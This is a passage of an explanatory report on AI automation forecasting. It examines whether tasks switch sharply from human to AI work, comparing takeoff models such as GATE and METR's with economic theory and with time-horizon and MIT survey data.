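The adjustment is modest because Davidson expects AI research and chip production, which don't deal with the public, to adopt AI quickly. But adoption can be delayed for other reasons. A chip maker can still spend months rebuilding its workflow around a new system, and the word "readily" allows it up to a year. The simulations suggest an upper limit on the delay. With no help from AI at all, the best-guess takeoff lasts about 12 years instead of 5, so a complete failure of claim 4 would add about seven years, compared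 with a year and a half for a 30 percent stretch.

Lowering the top threshold has an effect of similar size. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹ effective FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

### Stuck workers, doubtful investors and protected jobs

*GATE* lets users assume either that displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks or that they can't move at all. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of tasks and digital workers are unlimited. Tasks are complementary in *GATE*, so total output is limited by the scarcest ones, which here are the 10 percent left to people. If workers move freely, each of those tasks has ten times as many people as it started with. If they can't move, each has the same number as before, and the economy's combined labour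 input is a tenth of what it would be with free movement. In general, labour input in the two cases differs by a factor of 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks that AI can do.

The *GATE* paper describes free movement of workers between tasks as a relatively aggressive assumption and no movement as an extremely conservative one. Real workers fall somewhere in between, because changing work can mean retraining, searching for a job or moving house. The model has no setting for this intermediate case. The choice between the two assumptions affects the value of automation, and therefore how quickly the planner invests in more of it, but it doesn't change the thresholds.

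When the option for investor uncertainty is turned on, the planner assigns probabilities to the true automation curve and to false ones that match it up to some point and then go flat. Suppose the planner gives a 50 percent chance to the true curve, 25 percent to one that stops at 40 percent of tasks, and 25 percent to one that stops at 70 percent. Once AI automates more than 40 percent of tasks, the planner rules out the first false curve and raises the probability of the true one to 67 percent. The planner becomes certain of the true curve when AI passes 70 percent. Until then, uncertainty reduces investment and delays automation.

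This planner knows exactly what share of tasks AI can do, whereas real investors have to infer it from sales and demonstrations, as Davidson did when setting AI's starting point. The planner is also uncertain only about where the curve ends, and assumes throughout that tasks have thresholds.

Epoch AI published a review of *GATE* by the economist Ben Golub, who praised its treatment of bottlenecks but objected to its use of one fixed number to describe how people and AI complement each other. AI that at first makes experienced workers more valuable might later supervise or replace them, and Golub thought this could change the model's qualitative predictions. He also wanted a fuller discussion of new tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed, and a clearer account of the tradeoff between training and runtime compute. In *GATE*, larger AI models need less runtime compute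 to do complex tasks, yet the largest models usually cost the most per unit of text they produce. Both can be true if larger models solve problems more directly, but Golub wanted this explained.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had nearly the opposite worry, that the model in effect leaves out AI becoming faster or better than people. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation. Greenblatt also asked whether including runtime compute changed the results. Neither reviewer disputed the threshold rule in their written comments.

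Epoch AI, which built *GATE*, says that AI without a body would probably need robots and other equipment for some tasks, so assuming it can replace labour everywhere produces unrealistic results. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately spends 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on AI development.

Korinek and Suh consider a case in which society reserves some jobs for humans, and claim 4 never holds for those tasks. In their model, a protected job behaves like a task beyond the automation index, however simple it is. If a society protects 5 percent of tasks, machines never do more than the other 95 percent, and demand for labour remains even after AI can do every task.

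The effect on output depends on how well other tasks can substitute for the protected ones. If they can't at all, moving everyone into the protected 5 percent of tasks can raise output at most 20-fold. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of such bottlenecks, the limit is 20³, or 8,000-fold, ignoring shortages of machines and equipment. But protecting priests and judges would hardly affect when AI becomes able to do all tasks, because they don't design chips or algorithms.

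### What newer models do with thresholds

Updates to the Full Takeoff Model in 2025 kept the assumption of task thresholds but changed the inputs. One update guessed that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. It estimated those systems at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms, and extrapolated to a requirement of about 2 × 10³² for all tasks. The original model predicted full automation around 2040. Faster growth in compute and algorithms alone moved this to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. More aggressive and more conservative inputs gave dates from 2026 to 2035.

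The AI Futures Model changes the assumption more. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, describes how the model divides AI research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The model keeps a softened form of claim 1 for coding, where an AI contributes nothing to a task below the task's threshold and becomes steadily more efficient above it as effective compute grows. It drops claim 1 for research taste, which has no threshold and improves continuously.

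The model also uses AI's time horizon on coding tasks, rather than the human brain, as the guide to the top threshold. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which AI succeeds at a stated rate. The forecasters extrapolate it and guess what time horizon would be enough to replace all of a laboratory's coders. The model doesn't treat data separately because it implicitly assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for data shortages and unknown errors.

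METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight and removes the top threshold. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. In its model, the share of AI research and development that AI can automate is

f = 1 / (1 + (E/X)^v)

where X is the effective compute of the best AI, E is the level at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation follows from better AI. If v is 0.43, which is within METR's range, ten times as much effective compute as E automates 73 percent of tasks, a hundred times automates 88 percent, and 100,000 times automates 99.3 percent. The share never reaches 100 percent. On Davidson's best-guess curve, about 200 times the compute needed for half of the tasks is enough for all of them.

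METR's model has no final threshold beyond which every task is automated, but its median date for 99 percent automation is still in 2032. So a forecast of nearly complete automation doesn't depend on a final threshold. It does depend on the other thresholds, because in this model each task is done either by people or by AI, and AI does its tasks so fast that they never hold up the work.

That division affects how METR sets the starting point. METR assumes that AI made researchers between 1.33 and 2 times as productive in January 2026, and calculates the share of tasks automated, f, by setting this multiplier equal to 1/(1 − f). Under this formula, doubled productivity means that AI has automated half of the tasks. But if AI helped people do every task twice as fast and automated none of them, productivity would also double, and the formula would still give 50 percent automation. Because METR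 assumes claim 1 when it calculates the starting point, a good fit to productivity data can't confirm that claim.

### What varying the inputs leaves untested

A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see how far the results move. METR found that the forecast dates depend most on how quickly better AI leads to automation and on how fast software improvements get harder to find. It also found that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. These analyses show which inputs matter if the model's structure is right, but the *GATE* paper acknowledges that they can't fully address structural limitations. None of these models has an input that lets people and AI share a task instead of the task switching to AI all at once, so no run can show how much claim 1 matters.

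Changing one input at a time can also mislead. In Davidson's simulations, a wider effective FLOP gap slows takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because AI starts helping with research earlier. But if the gap is wide because organisations struggle to fit AI into their work, the same difficulty could make it harder for AI's output to compensate for scarce human work, and make models with high running costs not worth using. Full automation comes later than in the best-guess case if the gap widens from 10⁴ to 10⁷, the parameter for substitution between research tasks falls from −0.5 to −1.25, and extra runtime compute can no longer replace training.

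The Full Takeoff Model doesn't include data shortages, so it leaves out some possible futures. For example, AI might automate the easy tasks quickly and then run short of data for the rest, leading disappointed investors to cut their spending. Takeoff could last decades in that case, even if the compute requirement were modest. Because the model can't produce a long takeoff in this way, its difficulty in producing long takeoffs is only weak evidence against them.

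The AI Futures forecasters changed their views more because of changes to their model than because of new evidence. Their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the median arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later than their April 2025 model did. They attribute about two of those years to a change in how they model AI's help with research before that point, and another year to counting the compute used for experiments. The new model gives only a 9 percent chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old median.

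Testing a model against past data could expose this kind of error before the forecast date. METR thinks this test is probably infeasible for its own model, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

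## Economic theory of partly automated work

Economists model AI's effect on a task in two main ways. In a binary model, either a person or a machine does the task. In a graded model, a person still does the task, but AI reduces the time it takes. The forecasting models use only the binary form. Theory can show when the choice between the two forms matters and which observations would distinguish them, but not which one fits real tasks.

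### One job in both models

A hypothetical job consists of ten tasks, each taking four hours of a 40-hour week. A batch of work needs all ten in equal amounts. In the binary version, AI takes over three tasks completely. In the graded version, it cuts the time needed for each task by 30 percent. Either way, a batch now takes 28 hours of human work instead of 40. Someone who still works 40 hours can produce about 1.43 times as much, and an employer who wants no extra output needs seven people instead of ten.

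An observer who saw only output and headcount could not tell the two versions apart. They differ in how workers spend their day and in what happens if workers can't change tasks. Suppose the office employs ten specialists, one for each task. If AI takes over three tasks, three specialists have nothing to do, the other seven work at their old pace, and output stays the same until someone retrains. If AI speeds up all ten tasks, output can rise by 43 percent without anyone changing tasks.

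| | AI does three tasks | AI saves 30 percent on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per batch | 28 | 28 |
| Output of the same staff, if people can change tasks | 1.43 times | 1.43 times |
| Staff needed for the old output | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Output of ten specialists who can't change tasks | Unchanged | 1.43 times |
| Tasks people still do | 7 | 10 |

Which tasks disappear also affects who can do the job. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of an accounting clerk whose software takes over routine bookkeeping. The clerk still handles exceptions, solves problems and talks to clients. Fewer people qualify for that work, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software removes the most expert task instead, more people qualify and wages can fall. In the graded version, the clerk still needs every skill the job required before.

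Graded models can have bottlenecks too. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) found in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* that productivity depends heavily on tasks that few workers do. In the office of ten specialists, an AI tool that speeds up only nine of the ten tasks does not increase output.

### How scarce tasks limit output

In the invented job, the ten tasks can't stand in for one another at all. Across an economy they can to some extent, and then the binary and graded models stop agreeing even on output. Davidson gives a lower and an upper limit for the binary case. If AI automates a share x of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least

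1 / (1 − x)

and at most

1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how well plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. It is negative when tasks are complementary, and the more negative it is, the more the scarce work limits output. At Davidson's best guess of −0.5, the exponent is 3.

Suppose AI automates half of all tasks and workers move to the other half, doubling the number of people on each remaining task. If AI does just enough of its tasks to keep up, output doubles, which is the lower limit. If developers then run far more copies of the AI, its half of the work becomes abundant, which can raise output by up to another factor of four. Automating half of all tasks can therefore raise output at most eightfold.

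The exponent comes from the formula that combines the tasks. Total output is the sum of every task's output raised to the power ρ, with the whole sum then raised to the power 1/ρ. Because ρ is negative, a task done in unlimited quantity adds nothing to the sum. Only the human share, 1 − x, is left, with 1/(1 − x) units of labour on each task:

[(1 − x) × (1 / (1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

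In the graded model, AI that saves a share x of the time on every task multiplies output by exactly 1/(1 − x), for any value of ρ. No task becomes abundant, because each one still needs a person. This result therefore equals the lower limit of the binary model's result.

The upper limit is very sensitive to ρ, which can also be expressed as the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call complementary tasks "weak links" and set this elasticity at 0.3. Davidson's best guess for ρ is equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.67.

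| Share x | Graded model, and lower limit of binary model | Upper limit, Jones and Tonetti's elasticity | Upper limit, Davidson's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.95 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 7.2 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 1,000 |

Neither value rests on direct measurement. Davidson calls the evidence only weakly relevant. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper bounds, because some of the measured substitution comes from tasks switching from labour to capital. They also point out that computers' share of private business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, although computing power grew enormously. One would expect this if computing is abundant but the human work needed alongside it is scarce.

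Economists who agree on the formula disagree about how much automation rapid growth requires. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of weak links are automated. When Jones and Tonetti simulate AI as a continuation of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in *GATE* can pass 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated, though they consider the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

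These results conflict less than they seem to. *GATE* sets ρ at −0.65, so automating the first 30 percent of tasks could raise output up to 2.5-fold, ignoring machines and equipment. That would allow about five years of 20 percent growth, after which AI would have to take over more tasks to sustain that rate. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, the limit is 1.7-fold. But both sides assume that each task goes to either people or machines, so their dispute has no bearing on claim 1, that tasks switch sharply from one to the other.

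### When one task changes the value of another

Within a job, tasks can depend on one another more tightly than this formula allows. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the rest. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks and does each task better the more hours it gets.

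The newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the steps. A worker with h hours and n tasks spends h/n hours on each and reaches a quality of a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. A firm can rent a machine that does one task at quality θ. If it automates k tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining n − k, and output is

θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)

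Automation can raise output even if the machine is worse than the worker was, because the worker has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better. In the ten-task job, automating three tasks at the worker's old quality would raise output about 12-fold. That figure rests on the strong assumption that quality rises in proportion to hours, without limit, on all seven remaining tasks.

The same multiplication makes adoption lumpy. Suppose a job has three tasks and renting a machine costs 2 per task. Everything is measured relative to the worker's original quality and output, so both start at 1. The table shows output minus rent, before the worker's wage.

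| Machine quality | No tasks automated | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.69 | −4.0 |
| 1.30 | 1 | 0.93 | 1.07 | −3.8 |
| 3.25 | 1 | 5.3 | 27.7 | 28.3 |

At a machine quality of 1.25, the firm automates nothing. A 4 percent improvement leads it to automate two tasks at once, though automating either alone would still lose money. The worker keeps the last task until the machines are more than three times as good as the worker originally was, because a worker who spends the whole day on one task does it three times as well as before. An office handing several tasks to AI in the same month is therefore weak evidence for claim 1, since AI may have been improving gradually at all of them.

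Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a related result from the cost of checking. In their model a firm can leave a step to a person, or have AI attempt it and a person check the result, repeating this until the AI succeeds. It can also let AI do several consecutive steps and check only the last. Here is one of their examples, in units of a worker's time:

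| Step | Done by hand | One AI attempt, with checking | AI success rate | Expected time using AI for this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm assigns each step separately, the worker does steps 1 and 2 and AI does step 3, for a total of 35.4 units. If AI does all three in a row, the worker checks only the end result, which takes 4 units per attempt. All three steps succeed together in about 26 percent of attempts, so the expected total is 15.6 units. The firm therefore automates step 2, even though AI fails at it seven times out of ten and the worker does it in half the time.

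The order of the steps matters as well. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The cheapest plan uses AI for both of the steps it does well if they are next to each other, but uses no AI if they alternate with the other two. A single compute threshold for each task can't represent this, because the point at which a firm hands a step to AI depends on the steps around it.

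The size of these savings depends on the assumptions that checking the final result takes no longer when more steps led up to it, and that the check catches errors from all of them. A wrong figure in step 1 of a long report may be much harder to spot at the end. Demirer and colleagues also found in data on AI use that, among similar steps, those next to steps done by AI are more likely to be done by AI themselves. That fits the theory, but it could also happen if some workflows have better digital records throughout.

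### When automating a task pays

A firm with a capable AI still has to decide whether using it is worth the money. In simple form, it automates a task when

V × (h − m − c) > F

V is the number of times a year the firm does the task. Each time, it costs h to have a person do the task, or m to run the AI plus c to check its work. F is the yearly fixed cost, including the last-mile cost of fitting a general model to one firm's data, systems and quality standard.

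Suppose a person checks an insurance claim for $6, the AI does it for $0.50 in computing costs, and someone reviews the AI's answer for $1.50. The insurer saves $4 per claim. If the system costs $400,000 a year to set up and maintain, it pays for itself above 100,000 claims a year. An insurer with 500,000 claims a year buys it, and one with 20,000 doesn't, even though the AI works equally well for both insurers. If computing were free, the break-even point would fall only to about 89,000 claims. If reviewing an answer cost $5.50, the insurer would save nothing per claim, so the system wouldn't pay for itself at any volume.

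This threshold is economic and differs between firms. More compute can lower it, for instance if a better model needs less fitting or review, but so can higher wages, a merger or better records.

The incentive to automate a task also depends on how much of the job it makes up. The newsletter aleximas gives the example of a task that would cost $10 million to automate, in a job done by 200 people at $100,000 each. If this is the only task left to them, automating it saves $20 million a year. If it is one of twenty equal tasks, automating it frees 5 percent of their time, which is worth $1 million a year only if the firm can use that time. aleximas therefore predicts that firms will work harder to automate narrow jobs such as long-haul trucking than broad ones such as management consulting. A commenter on the post added that, for broad jobs, firms may wait until technology developed elsewhere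 can do nearly all the tasks, then automate the last one and replace the workers almost overnight.

Jones and Tonetti show that when machines improve smoothly, firms automate each task exactly when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in their estimates for the United States. They calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth. These figures are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks were automated when. The figures don't affect the theoretical point that a task can pass from people to machines all at once without any jump in what the machines can do or in what the firm produces.

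Checking may become the largest of these costs. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that compute and accumulated knowledge keep pushing down the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. They sort work by both costs:

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial" | "Runaway risk" |
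| Hard to automate | "Human artisan" | "Pure tacit" |

Catalini and colleagues point out that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. This counts against claim 3, since more training compute doesn't supply human checking. It counts less clearly against claim 4. They expect many firms to use AI without adequate checks, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk. In that case, expensive checking makes automation more dangerous but doesn't delay it.

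### Whether shared tasks are just smaller tasks

The strongest defence of claim 1 follows from Korinek and Suh's "atomistic" tasks. Suppose each of the ten tasks in the invented job consists of ten 24-minute operations, and AI takes over three operations in every task. AI then saves 30 percent of the time on each task, which is augmentation at the task level, but it does so by completely automating 30 of the 100 operations. On this view, augmenting a job is the same as automating some of its smallest parts, and graded models describe these binary changes in less detail.

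In Jones and Tonetti's model, a better computer makes machines better at the tasks they already do. People don't get better at their remaining tasks, but they become more valuable because their work complements the machines' work. Gans likewise notes that automating one task can look like augmenting the whole occupation.

But the defence makes it harder to use the upper limit on output. If AI has automated 30 percent of all operations, output can rise almost threefold under Davidson's formula, which is implausible within a single task. An AI that summarises each claim before a person decides on it saves time, but extra summaries can't replace the decision. Operations within a task are probably much harder to substitute for each other than tasks across an economy, so a modeller who divides work more finely should also change ρ.

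Handing work back and forth causes a bigger problem. In the example, the 30 automated operations save 12 hours a week, but if the worker needs five minutes to brief the AI and check each result, the hand-offs take up 2.5 of those hours. If the same work is divided into 4-minute operations, AI does 180 of them. The hand-offs then take 15 hours, more than the 12 hours saved, so the worker would be better off without AI. Grouping the operations into 30 blocks of six brings the hand-offs back down to 2.5 hours. Smaller operations may switch more sharply from manual to automated, but firms have less reason to hand them over one at a time. Firms hand over blocks instead, and Demirer and colleagues show that the best choice of blocks changes as AI improves.

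Jobs can also change without AI taking over any operation. According to *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), AI that only reduces the context lost when people pass work to each other can lead firms to regroup tasks into different jobs. AI can also help with a task without replacing any part of it. For example, a claims checker who reads a form more carefully because AI has marked one line still reads the form. A defender of atomistic tasks could reply that AI has taken over some smaller operation, such as deciding where to look. But if that reply is always available, no observation of a shared task could count against claim 1.

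Nobody observes work in such small parts. O\*NET doesn't record the order of even the broader tasks it lists, so Demirer and colleagues took the sequence of steps from business-process guides or had a language model generate it. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) classed 57 percent of conversations with the AI model Claude as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. It had no data on what users changed after leaving the chat, and a conversation that hands one simple step entirely to AI may be part of a larger job that a person directs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) instead grades whole tasks on a five-level scale of human involvement, from AI working alone to people remaining essential.

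The forecasting models require units of work that are each automated all at once and to which someone can assign a compute threshold. Davidson's thresholds, for example, come from estimates about recognisable work rather than 4-minute operations. Even if every small operation is automated all at once, a task made of many operations with different thresholds will be automated gradually.

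## Tests of whether AI success on a task jumps or climbs

If AI goes abruptly from failing at a task to succeeding at it, as claim 1 requires, its success rate should stay near zero as training compute grows, then rise close to 100 percent over a small further increase in compute. AI researchers were already debating such jumps in benchmark scores in 2022.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

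*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei and colleagues, plotted benchmark scores against training compute. On some benchmarks, scores stayed near chance for small language models and then rose sharply for larger ones. The paper called these abilities emergent because they could not be predicted from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the score can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily.

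If a task has 50 steps that must all be right, an AI that never repairs its own mistakes will complete it about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰) at 90 percent accuracy per step, and about 60 percent of the time at 99 percent accuracy. A gain of nine percentage points per step therefore raises the completion rate by about 60 points, so the same improvement looks more like a jump when finished tasks are scored instead of single steps.

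A firm that wants the whole task done without a person cares about the success rate on the whole task, so for that firm the jump is real, whatever causes it. Accuracy on each step matters more if a person stays involved. At 90 percent accuracy, the AI gets 45 of the 50 steps right, which may save a lot of time if someone can find the five errors.

The jump could still be gradual when measured against compute. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in training compute halves the error rate per step.

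| Training compute, relative to the first model | Accuracy per step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 95% | 8% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 98.75% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 73% |

Here, success rises from 0.5 to 60 percent over more than three orders of magnitude of compute. That is over half the range across which Davidson and *GATE* spread the thresholds for all tasks. Strict scoring can therefore make success rise late and fast, but still less sharply than the switch in those models.

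### METR's time horizons

METR has the longest-running measurements of how AI success changes with task length. It gives AI models tools for running code and a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and each model usually attempts each task six to eight times.

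To measure length, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the same tasks against the clock, and averages the successful times. Then it fits a curve for each AI model:

log-odds of success = s × log₁₀(h / t)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when success and failure are equally likely. The task's length is t, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the AI is expected to succeed half the time. The slope, s, is the drop in log-odds for each tenfold increase in length. If s is high, the AI succeeds at nearly all tasks somewhat shorter than its horizon and almost none somewhat longer.

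Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the other 26.

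*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a human work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

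The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

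### How steep the curve is

Two points on a model's curve are enough to calculate its slope. At 80 percent success, the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. Putting the 80 percent horizon into the formula as t gives

s = 1.386 / log₁₀(50 percent horizon / 80 percent horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour and 10 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon was 10.3 times as long, so the slope is about 1.4. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, measured on the smaller set of tasks that METR used in August 2025. Those figures give a slope of about 1.9.

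A few failures on easy tasks can flatten these slopes, even if the AI's performance on hard tasks is unchanged. METR (2026) refitted the Opus 4.6 curve as if the AI had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50 percent horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80 percent horizon rose to just over 2 hours, which implies a steeper slope of about 2.1.

Even on a steep curve of this kind, success can take a fairly long time to rise. With a slope of 1.4, the horizon has to grow about 100-fold for average success on tasks of a given length to rise from 20 to 80 percent. If horizons double every four months, that takes a little over two years, or about 20 months with GPT-5's slope. Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year in the Epoch AI data mentioned earlier, so it grows by roughly two orders of magnitude over either period.

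### The MIT survey of text tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech tested a much wider range of work and found that AI success falls far less steeply as tasks get longer. They contrast two patterns of progress. In a crashing wave, success drops steeply with task length, so a slightly better AI suddenly masters tasks that were just out of reach. In a rising tide, success barely drops with length, and a better AI does a little better at everything.

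The researchers started with the 18,786 tasks in the O\*NET database and had GPT-4 pick out those on which a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time, which left 11,768. GPT-5 then wrote examples of each task, about 150 words long, with all the information needed for a written answer. The July 2026 revision of the study covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example in at most 700 words.

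The raters were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They first confirmed that the example was realistic and representative. Then they scored the five answers, without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The scale describes how a manager would see the answer:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful without substantial or complete rework |
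| 4–6 | Useful with edits |
| 7 | Minimally sufficient without edits |
| 8 | As good as an average worker, without edits |
| 9 | Better than an average worker, without edits |

The study counts a score of 7 or more as success. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60 percent of answers reached that mark, 49.7 percent reached 8 and 27 percent reached 9.

Claim 1 leaves out answers that failed but that a worker could use after editing. The tenth percentile of the scores is 4, so no more than a tenth of answers scored below 4. At least three quarters of the failures were therefore usable after editing.

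In the July revision, the slope is 0.27, which means that for tasks with average success, a tenfold increase in length lowers the success rate by 6.6 percentage points. The slope is 0.26 if success means a score of at least 8, and 0.21 if it means a 9. The April version, based on about 17,000 ratings, had a slope of 0.31 at the basic standard. The table converts these slopes and those for software tasks into the same terms. The third row is Mertens and colleagues' own estimate from METR's original data.

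| Tasks and AI models | Slope | Success on a task ten times longer than the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, GPT-5 | 1.9 | 13% |
| Software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4 | 20% |
| Software tasks, original data | 1.08 | 25% |
| Text tasks, April version | 0.31 | 42% |
| Text tasks, July revision | 0.27 | 43% |

The slope also varies between kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of O\*NET's 22 job families, and in half of them they could not distinguish the slope from zero. These are some of the results:

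| Job family | Success rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 0.39 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 0.34 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 0.28 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 0.18 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Legal | 49.8% | Not distinguishable from zero |

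Legal work has the lowest success rate of the 22 families, but the data don't show that longer legal tasks are harder for AI than short ones. The differences between families shrank as more ratings were collected. In the April version, Mertens and colleagues found clear slopes in only about a quarter of the families, ranging from 0.25 to 0.93. In the July version, the clear slopes ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, so the steepest early slopes were probably chance results from small samples.

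### Larger models and newer models

The MIT data also allow comparisons of AI models with more than 100 billion parameters against smaller ones, and of models from 2025 against those from 2023 and 2024. The success rates below follow from the equations that Mertens and colleagues fitted in July.

| AI models | 10-minute task | 17-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 63% | 52% |
| Larger | 73% | 58% |
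| From 2023–2024 | 63% | 49% |
| From 2025 | 71% | 59% |

Larger models outperform smaller ones by more on short tasks than on long ones, while newer models outperform older ones by a similar amount on both. Both patterns hold when the researchers account for size and age together. Size tracks training compute more closely than age does, but only roughly, because developers can train a small model on a lot of data. Neither comparison shows a task length at which success jumps.

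In METR's software data, too, newer AI models seem to shift the curve without making it much steeper or flatter. METR tested several ways of fitting its curves, and predictions for tasks left out of the fit were most accurate when every model had the same slope.

The shift is much slower than for software tasks, though. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the log-odds of success for the best models of each period rise by 0.41 a year, which halves the failure rate every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Success on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, going from 20 to 80 percent would take nearly seven years, compared with about two for software tasks. At Epoch AI's growth rate, effective compute would grow by about seven orders of magnitude in that time, more than the whole gap between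 the first and last thresholds in Davidson's model or *GATE*. The seven-year figure is extrapolated from about two years of AI models, but it shows that these averages are far from jumping at a threshold.

### Why the slopes differ

The gap between the two studies is more likely to come from what the AI has to produce than from the subject of the work. One study used software tasks and the other used office work, but the slope for computer and mathematical jobs in the MIT data is 0.29, close to the average for all jobs. The difference in subject therefore can't explain much of the gap.

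In METR's tasks, an agent may have to find a bug, fix it, discover that the fix has broken something else, and continue until the program passes a test. One uncorrected mistake can make the whole attempt fail, as in the 50-step example. In the MIT survey, the AI writes a single answer of up to 700 words. A longer task there may require harder judgement or cover more material without adding many steps that depend on each other. Mertens and colleagues show that their equation can be interpreted this way, with a steeper slope in fields where longer tasks contain longer chains of dependent steps.

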